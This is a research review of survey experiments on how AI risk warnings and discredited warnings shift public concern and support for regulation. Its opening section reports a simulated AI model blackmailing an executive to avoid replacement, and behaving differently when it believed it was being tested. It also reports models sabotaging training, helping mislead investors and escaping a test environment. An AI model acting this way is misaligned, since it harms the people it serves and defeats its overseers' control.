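# Survey experiments on how AI risk messages and discredited warnings shift public concern

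## What is a cry-wolf effect, and how can a survey experiment measure a response to a warning?

A cry-wolf effect is a weaker response to a new warning because an earlier one was, or seemed, false. The name comes from Aesop's fable of a shepherd boy who raised so many false alarms that the villagers ignored him when a wolf came. Psychologists and economists have looked for the effect mostly in people's reactions to storm forecasts and machine alarms. Whether false alarms weaken responses to later warnings is also a question for artificial intelligence, especially for warnings about misalignment, which means an AI system pursuing aims its developers or users did not intend. Researchers mostly study public responses to these warnings through survey experiments, in which they show different messages to randomly chosen groups and then ask everyone the same questions.

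One well-known warning comes from *Agentic Misalignment*, a report by Anthropic, which makes the Claude models. Its researchers gave Claude Opus 4 control of email at a fictional company, where the model could read that an executive was having an affair and planned to replace it later that day. In 96 of 100 runs, it tried to blackmail him. In Fox Business' *Expert rips ‘irresponsible’ AI study over blackmail scenarios*, David Sacks, co-chair of the US President's Council of Advisors on Science and Technology, objected that the researchers had to rework the prompt more than 200 times to get their headline. Anthropic had already reported that it repeatedly rewrote the prompts to make harmful behaviour more likely, and that it knew of no such case in real use.

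The two sides agree on much of what happened, but Anthropic presented the result as an early warning, while Sacks dismissed it because of the engineering behind it. If many people come to agree with him, they may pay less attention to the next report of misalignment, including one about a real failure. Further reports have already appeared. *Agentic Misalignment in Summer 2026* (Lynch, Hughes and colleagues, 2026) describes newer models that secretly sabotaged a training run or helped a founder mislead his investors, again in simulations. It also mentions a real incident in which an autonomous agent published a personal attack on a volunteer who had rejected its code.

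Fear of a cry-wolf effect can also keep people from warning at all. The essay *How much should the ideal person cry wolf*, on the web forum LessWrong, suggests that people who see real risks from AI probably keep quiet because they fear their side will lose credibility if the harm they warn about doesn't happen. Whether failed warnings actually reduce the public's trust is a causal question, so answering it requires a comparison.

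### Measuring the response to one warning

In a survey experiment, a computer randomly assigns each respondent to a group. The treatment group reads a warning, the control group reads nothing or an unrelated text, and both then answer the same questions. Random assignment makes the groups alike on average in age, politics, earlier worry about AI and everything else, including unmeasured traits. Any difference in their answers is therefore the effect of the warning plus random noise, according to *10 Things to Know About Survey Experiments*, a guide from the governance research network EGAP.

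Suppose 2,000 people, half in a control group and half in a treatment group, rate their concern about AI from 0 to 10. The control group averages 5.0 and the treatment group 5.5, so the treatment effect is 0.5 points. Whether that is a lot depends on how much people's answers vary. If the standard deviation of the answers (roughly, their typical distance from the average) is 2.5 points, the standardised effect is 0.5 / 2.5 = 0.2. Standardising lets readers compare studies that use different scales. For example, a shift of 4 points on a scale from 0 to 100, with a standard deviation of 20, is also a standardised effect of 0.2. If the answers follow a bell curve, an effect of 0.2 means that the average person who read the warning is more concerned than about 58% of the control group, compared with 50% if the warning had no effect.

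The noise depends on the number of respondents. With 1,000 people in each group, the 95% confidence interval around that half point runs from about 0.3 to 0.7. With 100 in each, it runs from about −0.2 to 1.2, so the researchers could not rule out that the warning did nothing. A cry-wolf effect is the difference between how people respond to a warning after a discredited one and how they respond when no discredited one came before. It is harder to detect than the effect of a single warning. It may well be smaller, and measuring it takes a two-stage experiment, in which people get a first message and learn how it turned out before researchers measure their response to a later warning.

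*Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026) cautions that an average effect near zero may hide large positive and negative effects in different subgroups. This could easily happen with AI warnings. If a message raised concern by one point among half its readers and lowered it by one point among the other half, who saw it as hype, the average effect would be zero.

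A treatment text combines facts with a particular wording. Anthropic wrote of models that "independently and intentionally choose harmful actions", a phrase that attributes intentions to software. *Does Anthropomorphic Language Impact Public Perceptions of AI?* (2026) includes passages from the same report in its materials. A researcher who wants to know whether the blackmail result or the language around it affects people has to vary one and hold the other fixed.

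Results are much harder to interpret when everyone gets the same message. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) reports on a talk and two-sided conversation at Harvard University about existential risk, the risk that AI causes human extinction or permanent loss of control over humanity's future. The audience's median estimate of that risk, if AI development goes on unimpeded, rose from 50% to 70%. The rise is very unlikely to be due to chance. But there was no randomly assigned control group that did not hear the talk, and the audience had chosen to attend, with a median already at 50% beforehand. Some people may have raised their estimate because they guessed what the organisers hoped to see, which is called a demand effect. Random assignment does not remove that problem, since readers of a frightening text can also guess its purpose. The rise was smaller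 among people who already knew the subject well. One possible reason is pretreatment, meaning earlier exposure to similar messages, which can hide or shrink an effect.

The Harvard survey asked respondents for a probability and whether AI risk should be a global priority, and 96% agreed afterwards that it should. These are different outcomes, and experiments on AI warnings use several more. Concern is how worried people say they are. The estimated probability of catastrophe is more exact because it is a number, though a respondent may write 50% to mean that she has no idea. Policy support is stated agreement with measures such as a regulator, a licence or a pause in AI development.

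Credibility is how expert and honest people think the warner is. LeClerc and Joslyn's *The Cry Wolf Effect and Weather‐Related Decision Making* (2015) studied it through trust in temperature forecasts. Participants rated their trust on a six-point scale from "not at all" to "completely", according to PR Newswire's *Bad Weather Warnings Most Effective If Probability Included, New Research Suggests*.

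Behaviour, such as signing a petition or giving money, is the hardest outcome for a survey to observe. Weather researchers can measure it more easily. Hembach-Stunden, Vorlaufer and Engel (2024), in *False and missed alarms in seasonal forecasts affect individual adaptation choices*, gave British participants 500 points a round and asked how many they would spend on protection against an extreme season. Their choices affected their final payout. The study used a sliding scale because a false alarm may lead people to do less rather than nothing, which a yes-or-no choice would miss.

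Credibility and willingness to act don't always change together, and for AI they might even move in opposite directions. *Socio-economic value of data-driven eruption forecasts* (2026), a paper on volcano warnings, describes the cry-wolf effect as a loss of both. With a volcano, the two naturally fall together because the forecaster doesn't create the danger. But an AI company warns about its own products, so someone who decides that it exaggerates may trust it less and, for that reason, want the government to regulate it more. A study that measured only policy support would then find no cry-wolf effect, or a reversed one, even though the company had lost credibility.

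### Four ways to discredit a warning

A discredited warning is one that the audience has been given a reason, good or bad, to think was false, exaggerated, staged or self-serving. This commonly happens when a forecast date passes without the predicted event, a demonstration proves to be artificial, the warner turns out to have an ulterior motive, or someone retracts a mistaken claim.

When the date given in a warning passes without disaster, that often doesn't show the warning was wrong. People usually warn of very bad events while those events are still improbable, as *How much should the ideal person cry wolf* points out, so most good warnings won't be followed by the event. Someone who warns of a 5% chance of disaster this year also expects the year to pass without one. A warning that people heed may also prevent the event that would have vindicated it. Even when no disaster follows, the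 people who raised the alarm don't always lose their credibility. *Socio-economic value of data-driven eruption forecasts* gives the example of the La Soufrière evacuation of 1976–77, which later opinion held justified even though no major eruption followed.

Critics say the blackmail study is artificial, and Anthropic concedes much of this. The scenarios closed off ethical options, leaving the model to choose between failure and harm. They also placed the affair and the shutdown so close together that the model may have been inclined to use the information simply because it was there. But when the researchers removed both the threat of replacement and the conflict over goals, no model blackmailed anyone. In a variant that asked Claude Opus 4 to consider whether it was in a test, it blackmailed in 55.1% of the runs where it stated that the situation was real, and in 6.5% of those where it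 stated that it was being evaluated. This is some evidence against the idea that the model was merely playing along, though a model's stated reasoning may not match what drives its behaviour. The artificial setup seriously weakens any inference about how often models would blackmail people in ordinary use, but it has much less effect on the claim that they can.

The most prominent charge against AI warnings in 2026 has been that they serve the companies' own interests. In Jacobin's *AI Doomsaying Is an Aggressive Sales Pitch* (2026), Richard Seymour argues that the industry talks of extinction to present its work as supremely important and deserving of huge investment. Hussain (2026), in *Who's afraid of 'rogue AI'?*, describes a *New York Post* investigation that accused OpenAI and Anthropic of overselling incidents to win rules that would keep out competitors. The incidents were real, not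 simulated. OpenAI had reported that two of its models broke out of a test environment and got into the website of another company, Hugging Face. Critics accepted that something had gone wrong but attributed it to a badly secured test.

Alexander (2026), in *AI Safety Is Not A Corporate Plot*, calls all such stories false. He argues that company leaders gave the same warnings before they had companies, and that experts without company ties are just as worried. He cites a 2024 survey of 1,580 AI researchers, mostly academics, in which over half put the chance of human extinction or a similarly severe loss of power at 10% or more. This is strong evidence that the concern did not start as marketing, but it doesn't show whether a particular company exaggerated a particular incident, which is the narrower charge Hussain reports.

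Retraction works differently because the warner reports the mistake. If a developer withdraws an alarming result after finding that its scoring program had counted harmless emails as threats, readers may think less of the developer's competence but more of its honesty. A single question about trust would combine these two effects and might show no change.

### How much discounting is reasonable?

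Someone who trusts a warner less after a false alarm is not necessarily making a mistake. Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a belief in the light of evidence, gives the response of an ideally rational listener:

posterior odds of danger = prior odds × P(warning if danger) / P(warning if no danger)

The odds of danger are the chance that it is real divided by the chance that it isn't, so a listener who at first thinks there is a 10% chance of danger puts the odds at 1 to 9. She expects the warner to speak up 90% of the time when there is danger (the detection rate) and 10% of the time when there is none (the false-alarm rate). A warning is then 0.9 / 0.1 = 9 times as likely if the danger is real as if it isn't. Multiplying 1/9 by 9 gives even odds, so the warning raises her belief from 10% to 50%.

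In practice she doesn't know the false-alarm rate and has to learn it. We can describe her uncertainty with a Beta distribution, which works like a tally. Beta(1,9) represents ten occasions without danger, on which the warner gave one false alarm and stayed silent nine times. Its mean, her estimate of the false-alarm rate, is 1/10. After she sees an actual false alarm, the tally becomes Beta(2,9) and the mean rises to 2/11, or about 18%. The next warning is then only 0.9 / (2/11) = 4.95 times as likely under danger as under safety, so her odds of danger are 4.95 / 9 = 0.55, a probability of about 35%.

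One false alarm has cost the next warning 15 percentage points, and she has done nothing irrational.

The size of the drop depends heavily on how well she knew the warner. With a long record behind the same 10% average, say Beta(10,90), one false alarm would leave her at 48% after the next warning. With almost no record, Beta(0.1,0.9), she would end up at 15%. Most people know very little about how often AI developers raise false alarms, so it could be sensible for the public to discount their warnings steeply after a false alarm. Recovery is slow in this model because it takes nine correct silences to bring Beta(2,9) back to an average of 10%, and news outlets rarely report correct silences.

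The other kinds of discrediting fit the same formula. If a listener thinks a company would warn 90% of the time whether or not there was danger, because warnings sell its product, the ratio is 1 and her estimate stays at 10% whatever the company announces. A false alarm might also change her mind about the danger itself. Suppose it halves her prior to 5% and raises her estimate of the false-alarm rate to 2/11. The next warning then raises her estimate of the danger to only about 21%. The fall reflects both distrust of the warner and a lower prior estimate of the risk, and a researcher who asks only about the probability of catastrophe cannot separate them.

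*How much should the ideal person cry wolf* argues that if a disaster would do a hundred times as much harm as the precaution, it is worth accepting up to 99 false alarms to stop one disaster. By that standard, a listener should act whenever the chance of danger is above 1%, and a listener who puts it at 35% is far above the threshold. Designers of alarm systems reason similarly. According to *Effects of Trust, Self-Confidence, and Feedback on the Use of Decision Automation*, they set thresholds very low to avoid missing a danger, and most of the resulting alarms are false. One reader of the LessWrong essay objected that the shepherd and his neighbours have different stakes. If a wolf attack would be only ten times as bad for the neighbours as turning out, they will rationally give up on him long before he thinks they should. The stakes may also differ between AI researchers and a public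 that would bear the burden of a pause.

A weaker response after a false alarm does not prove bias, because people's earlier beliefs about the danger and the warner may justify some of the drop. Researchers need to ask about those beliefs before the false alarm, then compare the actual drop with the one those beliefs would justify.

Researchers can observe this learning in laboratory experiments on alarms because each participant faces many trials and gets quick feedback on each. LeClerc and Joslyn had people decide repeatedly whether to salt a town's roads against ice, and Hembach-Stunden and colleagues ran ten simulated seasons. A respondent in an AI survey reads one or two warnings about a danger that may take years to appear, and usually has only someone else's word that the earlier warning was false.

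## Do messages about AI risk raise concern and support for regulation?

Warnings about AI have a small effect on people's views, which a false alarm could then weaken. When people read about AI causing a catastrophe, their belief that it could do so rises by roughly 0.2 to 0.3 standard deviations. Messages about more ordinary dangers, such as job losses, raise support for government action by a little over 0.1 standard deviations, from a level that is already high.

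### Headlines about extinction

*Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (Hoes and Gilardi, 2025) reports three experiments with 10,800 people recruited through Prolific, a website that pays people to take part in research. Hoes and Gilardi preregistered all three, recording their hypotheses before collecting data so that they could not later pick only the ones that worked. The first experiment, in February 2024, had 3,000 American participants. The second, in May, had 1,500 Americans and 1,500 Britons, and the third, in June, had 4,800 Americans.

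In each experiment, the control group saw no headlines, while everyone else saw five news headlines with the opening lines of each story. Some people saw only stories about existential threats, some only stories about harms that AI already causes, such as bias and misinformation, and some only stories about AI's benefits. The researchers had ChatGPT rewrite real headlines in the style of the New York Times so that the texts would differ in content but not in writing style or political slant.

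In the first experiment, Hoes and Gilardi asked participants how likely AI was to cause, or be capable of causing, each of several problems. They then realised that the answers might mix up how probable a harm is with how serious it would be. In the second experiment, they therefore asked separately how likely each outcome was within ten years and how significant it would be if it happened. They used all three measures in the third experiment.

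People who read the existential headlines rated AI as more capable of causing an existential catastrophe than the control group did. On a 1-to-5 scale, the difference was 0.28 points in the first experiment and 0.25 in the third. The third experiment also used a 1-to-10 scale, on which the difference was 0.31 points, a much smaller share of the scale.

The ten-point result is also statistically weaker. Hoes and Gilardi registered 69 hypotheses. Testing that many at the usual 5% threshold would produce three or four significant results by chance, on average, even if the headlines had no effect, so they corrected their p-values (a p-value is the probability of a difference at least as large as the one observed if the headlines had no effect). In the third experiment, the corrected p-value was 0.01 on the five-point scale, but on the ten-point scale the correction raised it from 0.04 to 0.25.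 The headlines very probably changed what people think AI could do, but the size of the change is uncertain.

Even after reading about extinction, people thought AI was more likely to cause present harms, such as misinformation, than a catastrophe for all humanity. Yet they rated the two kinds of harm as about equally significant if they happened, which is odd because such a catastrophe would be far worse than a rise in misinformation. Perhaps many respondents did not picture the catastrophe literally, or gave a high rating to anything that sounded serious.

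### Does talk of extinction distract from present harms?

Hoes and Gilardi designed their experiments around the common complaint that extinction warnings are so dramatic that they draw attention away from harms people could act on now. As an example of this complaint, *Big bang, low bar*, a paper on how the public arena handles risk, quotes the editors of *Nature*, who in 2023 urged people to "stop talking about tomorrow's AI doomsday when AI poses risks today".

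If this happens within individuals, people who have just read about extinction should rate present harms lower than the control group does. The second experiment partly supported this prediction. Those who read about extinction rated the impact of present harms 0.42 points lower on the ten-point scale, with a corrected p-value of 0.051, just above the usual 0.05 threshold. But they also rated those harms as 0.36 points more likely, a difference that was not significant after correction. In the larger third experiment, their ratings of impact and likelihood were 0.11 and 0.07 points above the control group's, and neither difference was distinguishable from zero.

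In the third experiment, the effect on the impact rating was near zero, and the estimate was precise enough to rule out a fall as large as the 0.42 points in the second experiment. The uncorrected p-value of 0.45 implies a 95% confidence interval from about −0.2 to 0.4. However, half of the second sample was British and the third was entirely American, so the third experiment cannot rule out some distraction among British readers.

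The LessWrong essay *Worries about AI are usually complements not substitutes* treats the finding as part of a general pattern in which worries about AI add to each other. The data give this some support. In the first experiment, the extinction headlines raised the rating of AI's capability to cause present harms by 0.18 points on the five-point scale, and this result remained significant after the correction. The third experiment found a rise of 0.12 points, which was not significant after the correction. If worries about AI rise together, they may also fall together, so a discredited extinction warning could leave people less concerned about deepfakes or biased decisions. The three experiments did not test this, since nobody told the participants that a headline was false.

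Ratings are also a lenient test of distraction, because respondents can rate every harm highly, while newspapers have limited front-page space and legislatures have limited time. The review *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) accepts the result as evidence against distraction in individuals, but considers it an open question whether funding, expertise and regulators' attention are diverted. It cites Domínguez Hernández and colleagues, who argue that influential governance agendas can make documented harms less visible.

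*Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (2025) breaks one institutional version of the complaint into two steps. Talk of existential risk brings AI more hype and investment, which then distract from the harms AI causes today. Both steps are doubtful. The release of ChatGPT may have caused the investment, which then led to more worry about extinction, and more investment need not mean less attention to present harms. To test these steps, researchers would have to track measures such as press coverage, grants and parliamentary time around prominent extinction warnings. Hoes is fairly careful in the University of Zurich's *Current AI Risks More Alarming than Apocalyptic Future Scenarios*, where she says that discussion of long-term risks does not "automatically" come at the expense of alertness to present ones, a weaker claim than her paper's title makes.

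### Support for regulation

Battiston, Boffa and colleagues (2026), in *Why Artificial Intelligence is not a Salient Issue*, tested whether messages change the demand for government action. In late 2024, they surveyed 11,418 people in the US, Germany and Italy. The danger in their messages was economic rather than existential. Participants read either a made-up three-paragraph political statement or no statement. The pessimistic version predicted fewer jobs and worse working conditions and promised policies to protect workers. An optimistic version predicted new jobs and promised to promote AI, and a balanced one combined the two.

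In the control group, 64% wanted politicians to intervene on automation and AI. The pessimistic statement raised that share by 6.7 percentage points and the balanced one by 4.0, while the optimistic one lowered it by 2.6. The standard deviation of a yes-or-no answer is √(p(1 − p)), where p is the share who say yes. With p = 0.64, the standard deviation is 0.48, so the standardised effect of the pessimistic statement is 0.067 / 0.48 = 0.14.

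The pessimistic statement also contained a promise to act, so some of that effect may come from hearing a politician propose intervention rather than from the bad news. Simply mentioning the subject may also contribute, because all three statements, even the optimistic one, slightly increased support for regulation, redistribution and education when participants chose a preferred policy from a list. But participants had clearly taken in what they read, since the share who mentioned job losses when explaining their view rose by 12.1 percentage points after the pessimistic statement and fell by 2.9 after the optimistic one.

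The pessimistic statement had more effect on people who were initially positive about the technology, and the optimistic one on people who were initially negative. This makes sense if people respond mostly to arguments they have not already accepted. It also means the average effect of a pessimistic message may come largely from people who were not worried before.

Battiston and colleagues also offered participants a choice of petitions on Change.org. About 43% said they intended to sign one, but only about 3% of the sample did. The optimistic and balanced statements reduced stated willingness to sign by about 3 percentage points. The gap between intending to sign and signing is a good reason to be cautious about any experiment that measures only stated support.

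A longer text about a wider range of dangers also had little effect on views of regulation. In May 2024, 877 Americans read a mock news article of about 400 words on the harm AI could do to jobs, health care, public safety and education, while 1,330 others read only a short definition of AI. On seven-point scales, readers of the article rated AI's future impact 0.80 points more negatively, but they rated federal regulation only 0.21 points more important. The standardised effect on regulation, calculated here from the p-value and group sizes, is about 0.12. Both differences may be somewhat inaccurate because the researchers removed anyone who spent less than 30 seconds on the article, but could not apply that rule to the control group, which had no article to read. Impatient people therefore remained only in the control group, so random assignment no longer guarantees that the two groups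 are alike.

Support for regulating AI may already be too high to rise much further. Lundgren and Tallberg (2026), in *Governing Artificial Intelligence*, surveyed 14,239 people in seven countries and found strong support in all of them. Their experiment randomly varied the features of proposed rules, such as whether the aim was safety or innovation and whether governments or technology firms would write them. It did not test the effect of a warning, because everyone read the same short introductions to AI in the workplace, policing and warfare, which described both benefits and risks.

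In Lundgren and Tallberg's study, participants chose proposals aimed at safety about 12 percentage points more often than those aimed at innovation. The gap was wider among participants who saw AI as risky. This does not show that a message that makes AI seem riskier would widen the gap, because the study did not randomly assign people's views of the risk. People who find AI risky may differ from others in many ways that also affect what they want from governments.

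### Message length and expert readers

In March 2020, more than two years before ChatGPT, Bingaman, Brewer and colleagues (2021) tested one-sentence messages about AI in *Siri, Show Me Scary Images of AI*. They asked 1,936 Americans about developing, funding or banning AI. Before answering, some read a "Pandora's box" message saying that AI "brings many dangers, will disrupt lives, and could spell the end of humanity". Others read a "social progress" message saying that AI makes people safer and solves many of the world's problems. The rest read both messages or neither.

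Support for AI, on a scale from 0 to 4, averaged 2.41 after the Pandora's box frame, 2.50 with no frame and 2.59 after the social progress frame. Only the gap between the two frames, which compares a warning with praise, was statistically significant. Bingaman and colleagues put it at 0.17 standard deviations. Compared with no message, the warning lowered support by only 0.09 points, or about 0.10 standard deviations. With fewer than 500 people in each group, the 95% confidence interval runs from about −0.22 to 0.03 standard deviations, so the warning may have had no effect.

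Pictures alone had no clear effect either, but the combination of pictures and text did. Support was lowest (2.22) among people who saw the warning with images of menacing AIs from *The Terminator* and *Avengers: Age of Ultron*, and highest (2.70) among those who saw the positive sentence with images of Alexa and Siri.

A longer reading had a clearer effect in *Does Anthropomorphic Language Impact Public Perceptions of AI?*, which surveyed 815 Americans in early 2026, before and after they read about AI. Most of them read neutral explanations, with or without humanlike descriptions of the technology, and this difference in wording had little or no effect. But 97 people read excerpts from three articles on catastrophic risks and major harms to society, including a claim that AI may soon rival the power of nuclear weapons, and their views shifted substantially. The researchers included this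 group to check that one reading session could change opinions at all. Without it, the wording might have seemed to have no effect only because the questions were not sensitive enough to detect one. A test of the cry-wolf effect needs a similar check, because if nobody responds to the second warning, the results will look the same whether or not the first was discredited.

AI experts may be harder to persuade than the public. In *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, Field (2025) emailed 1,090 people who had worked or published on machine learning, and 111 took part. They rated nine statements about AI risk, read one of four randomly assigned texts and then rated the statements again. Three texts warned of danger: an excerpt by the AI researcher Stuart Russell, a famous essay by Bill Joy that deals mostly with other technologies, and a vivid near-future scenario by Leopold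 Aschenbrenner. The fourth, the baseline, was a *WIRED* article on preventing malicious uses of AI that didn't mention existential risk.

After reading, the experts agreed slightly less that catastrophic risks are overstated and slightly more that technical researchers should be concerned about them. Neither shift was statistically significant, and reactions to Aschenbrenner's scenario were similar to reactions to the *WIRED* article. Field suggests that experts hold coherent worldviews that resist change, but the sample is too small to tell whether that is right. Only 87 people continued past the reading, or about 22 per text, and a simple comparison of two groups that size will usually miss any effect smaller than about 0.6 standard deviations. Asking the same people before and after makes the comparison more precise, but probably not enough to detect an effect of 0.2 standard deviations.

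Russell's excerpt got the best ratings for being plausible and convincing. Some of the experts dismissed what they had read, in terms critics of AI warnings often use. One complained, "There is no evidence, just the usual dramatic narrativization of events."

### Studies without a control group

Some of the most striking figures come from studies in which everyone received the warning. In 2023, Alexia Georgiadis showed 500 American and Dutch participants a news article or video about the dangers of AI, such as a CNN item on Stephen Hawking's fear that it could end the human race. She asked them before and afterwards how likely AI was to cause human extinction in the next century, and the average answer rose from 13.5% to 20.3%, according to the Existential Risk Observatory's *Paper Summary*. The Observatory, where Georgiadis did the research, campaigns for more public awareness of such risks.

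Georgiadis also asked participants, before and after seeing an item, to list the events most likely to cause human extinction. She counted the item as effective if a participant added AI to the list or moved it up, and as ineffective if AI stayed in place or dropped. By this measure, the items raised awareness in 40% of participants. But the measure doesn't subtract participants who moved AI down, so if some people's lists changed at random, those who happened to move AI up would still count as successes.

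*Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* reports on surveys of the audience at a Harvard event in March 2026, where Nate Soares, one of the study's two authors, argued that advanced AI threatens human extinction. Respondents estimated existential risk by choosing among seven ranges. The average estimate rose from 50.5% to 56.9%, and 61% of respondents chose the same range both times. The median rose from 50% to 70%, which makes the change look larger than it was because those figures are the midpoints of two neighbouring ranges. These results cover the 89 people who answered both surveys, out of about 180 who attended. Another 40 answered only the first. If people who disagreed with Soares were more likely to skip the second survey, the results overstate the effect on the audience as a whole.

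Neither rise is a treatment effect. The change between two answers has two parts:

change in answers = effect of the message + change that would have happened anyway

People may change their answer because the first survey got them thinking, or because they had no firm opinion and picked a different number. In an experiment, researchers can use the control group's change to estimate how much answers would have shifted without the message, then subtract it. Suppose half of the Harvard audience had attended a talk on another subject and raised its average estimate by 4 points from answering twice. The effect of Soares's event would then be 2.4 points rather than 6.4. If that half had instead lowered its estimate by 2 points, the effect would be 8.4. Without a control group, researchers can't tell which figure is closer to the truth.

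In a pilot study posted on the Effective Altruism Forum, Noah Wilson gave each of 100 Americans one of four short texts on AI risk, then asked how reading it had affected them. 79% said they had become more concerned, and about 80% said they had become more supportive of federal regulation. A further problem with this study is that Wilson never asked for their views beforehand, so respondents had to remember what they used to think and judge how far they had moved. They could also tell from the question what kind of answer was expected. Twenty of them were his friends and family, who had probably heard him talk about the subject before.

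Wilson assigned the four texts to different people, so he could compare the texts with each other. He reports an effect size, Cohen's f, of 0.23 for concern and 0.18 for regulation, and takes this as evidence that such readings shift opinion. But Cohen's f measures how far the average responses to the four texts differ from one another, relative to how much individual answers vary. It would be zero if all four texts shifted opinion equally, whether by a lot or not at all. With about 25 people per text, chance alone would typically produce a value near 0.18, so his figures are no evidence that the texts differ in their effects or that they shift opinion.

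### Comparing the effects

Hoes and Gilardi report their effects in raw points, so comparing them with the others takes some guesswork. In other AI surveys with similar five-point scales, standard deviations range from about 0.9 (Bingaman and colleagues) to 1.3 (Field). If Hoes and Gilardi's answers varied similarly, their rises of 0.25 and 0.28 points correspond to about 0.2 to 0.3 standard deviations.

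Effects this small make a cry-wolf effect hard to detect. If a first warning raises concern by 0.2 standard deviations and a false alarm halves the response to the next one, researchers have to detect a difference of 0.1 standard deviations. That is no bigger than the effect that Bingaman and colleagues could not distinguish from zero.

| Study | Sample | Message | Outcome | Standardised effect |
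|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hoes and Gilardi, first experiment | 3,000 Americans | Five headlines on existential threats | AI's capability to cause existential catastrophe | 0.2 to 0.3 (estimate) |
| Hoes and Gilardi, third experiment | 4,800 Americans | Five headlines on existential threats | AI's capability to cause existential catastrophe, five-point scale | 0.2 to 0.3 (estimate) |
| Hoes and Gilardi, third experiment | 4,800 Americans | Five headlines on existential threats | Likelihood of present harms | Near 0 |
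| Battiston and colleagues | 11,418 people in the US, Germany and Italy | Pessimistic political statement on jobs | Demand for political intervention | 0.14 |
| Mock-article experiment, May 2024 | 2,207 Americans | News article on AI's dangers | Importance of federal regulation | About 0.12 |
| Bingaman and colleagues | 959 Americans | One-sentence warning | Support for AI | −0.10 (may be 0) |
| Field | 87 AI experts | One of three texts on danger, or a baseline text | Views on catastrophic risk | No clear effect |
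| Georgiadis, in the Existential Risk Observatory summary | 500 Americans and Dutch | News article or video | Probability of extinction | None: no control group |
| *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* | 89 attendees | Talk and discussion | Probability of existential catastrophe | None: no control group |
| Wilson | 100 Americans | One of four short texts | Self-reported change in concern | None: no control group |

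## Which harms, stories and emotional tones move people most?

In a survey, Americans said messages about jobs and children would be most likely to make them act on AI, and messages about extinction least likely. The survey did not measure whether any message changed people's minds, but an experiment did. In it, a frightening article about existential risk raised readers' sense of danger more than a hopeful one, though they found the frightening article less credible.

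### Jobs and children against extinction

Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025), in *From Catastrophic to Concrete*, argue that talk of extinction has failed to mobilise the public, and that campaigners should start with harms people already worry about. In October 2025, they tested 18 short messages on 1,063 Americans, with three messages for each of six themes: jobs, children, mental health, inequality, weapons of mass destruction and existential risk.

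The study used maximum difference scaling, a method common in market research. Each respondent answered 15 questions, each showing four of the 18 messages, picked at random. Respondents chose the message most likely to make them take action, such as signing a petition or contacting their local representative, and the one least likely to. These two choices settle five of the six possible comparisons between pairs of messages, leaving only the order of the middle two unknown.

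The simplest way to score a message is:

score = (times chosen as best − times chosen as worst) / times shown

In a survey of this size, each message appears about 3,500 times. If respondents chose a message as best 1,400 times and as worst 500 times, its score would be 900 / 3,500, or about 0.26. Every question produces exactly one best and one worst, so the average score is roughly zero, however persuasive the messages are. Even if none of the 18 messages had any effect, respondents would still have to choose, and some messages would still score higher than others.

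The method prevents respondents from rating everything highly, as they often do on ordinary scales, but it can't show a change in concern. Suppose one message raises a woman's willingness to sign a petition about AI and jobs from 7 to 7.1 out of 10, and another raises her willingness to sign one about extinction from 3 to 4. She will probably say that the jobs message is more likely to make her act, although the extinction message changed her willingness ten times as much. Measuring such changes would take a survey experiment with a separate group for each theme.

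Messages about jobs had the highest average score. Children came second, and the three messages about them scored similarly. Messages on weapons of mass destruction did modestly well, and existential risk came last. Trippenbach and colleagues call existential risk the lowest-performing theme "across all demographics" in their abstract, but in their results it came fourth of six among 18- to 24-year-olds and second to last in some other groups.

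Each theme had only three messages, so one poor message could lower its average a lot. Mental health scored poorly largely because of one message, in which someone recalled an AI therapist that made them doubt what was real. Without that message, the theme's average was about zero. The existential messages may also have been weak examples of their kind, and Trippenbach and colleagues acknowledge that they could test only a few of many possible wordings.

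It is also unclear whether the winning theme would lead to political action. In focus groups, people cared a lot about jobs but rarely connected the risk to politics, and often thought it was up to them to retrain. The survey asked people to predict their own behaviour, but such predictions are a poor guide to what people do, as Battiston and colleagues found with petitions.

Trippenbach and colleagues work for the campaign agency Blue State, the think tank Centre for Future Generations, and the Seismic Foundation, which tries to raise public concern about AI, so they have a professional interest in what mobilises people. But they also want to prevent catastrophe, so their result is awkward for many of their natural allies and hard to see as merely self-serving. They hope that anger about jobs and chatbots will produce rules that also reduce catastrophic risks, such as safety tests before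 release and independent audits. They call this outcome "contingent" and did not test it in their survey.

### Is extinction a poor message?

Two weeks before the message test, a survey that asked 2,000 American adults to rate reasons not to develop advanced AI produced a different ranking. According to the Future of Life Institute's *The U.S. Public Wants Regulation (or Prohibition) of Expert‑Level and Superhuman AI* (2025), the reasons with the most support concerned human extinction or enfeeblement and the concentration of power. The institute campaigns for limits on advanced AI, and its question made this answer more likely, since extinction is a much more obvious objection to superhuman AI than to a chatbot.

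In October 2025, the website Clearer Thinking asked 403 Americans to rate their concern about 16 possible problems (Travis M., *Study Report*). Misinformation ranked first, jobs fourth, superintelligence thirteenth and relationships with AI fifteenth. Trippenbach and colleagues, however, recommend relationships and children as the two best themes for engaging people. Average concern about superintelligence was still above "somewhat concerned", so its low rank did not mean that people dismissed it.

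An older poll, reported in Rethink Priorities' *Why some people disagree with the CAIS statement on AI*, is consistent with this. It found that 59% of Americans agreed with a 2023 statement by the Center for AI Safety that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority. Among those who disagreed, 23.4% rejected the idea that AI would cause extinction, and many argued that other threats were more imminent. Someone who thinks climate change or war is more urgent may still accept that AI could be catastrophic.

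Messages about extinction can also change beliefs. In Hoes and Gilardi's experiment, such headlines raised people's ratings of AI's capability to cause a catastrophe. This is compatible with the low scores in the message test, because a reader may come to believe that AI could destroy humanity and still be more willing to sign a petition about their children's safety than one about extinction.

Trippenbach and colleagues overstate their findings when they conclude that existential risk "is not an effective theme for engaging the public". A campaign that wants signatures and can use only one message has some reason to choose jobs or children. But if it is trying to convince people that AI could cause a catastrophe, the message test is no reason to change the subject, because participants didn't say how likely they thought a catastrophe was.

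### Fear, hope and credibility

In her master's dissertation at Oxford, Johanna Roniger varied the tone of a warning. She randomly assigned 1,200 Americans to a control group or one of three articles about AI catastrophe. All three articles said that future AI systems might cause a disaster through misuse or by getting out of control. The fear article covered only the risks, the hope article emphasised promising efforts to reduce them, and the mixed article moved from fear to hope. The study dates from the first years after ChatGPT's release, and Roniger copied its policy questions from polls conducted in 2023, when a six-month pause in AI development was a prominent proposal.

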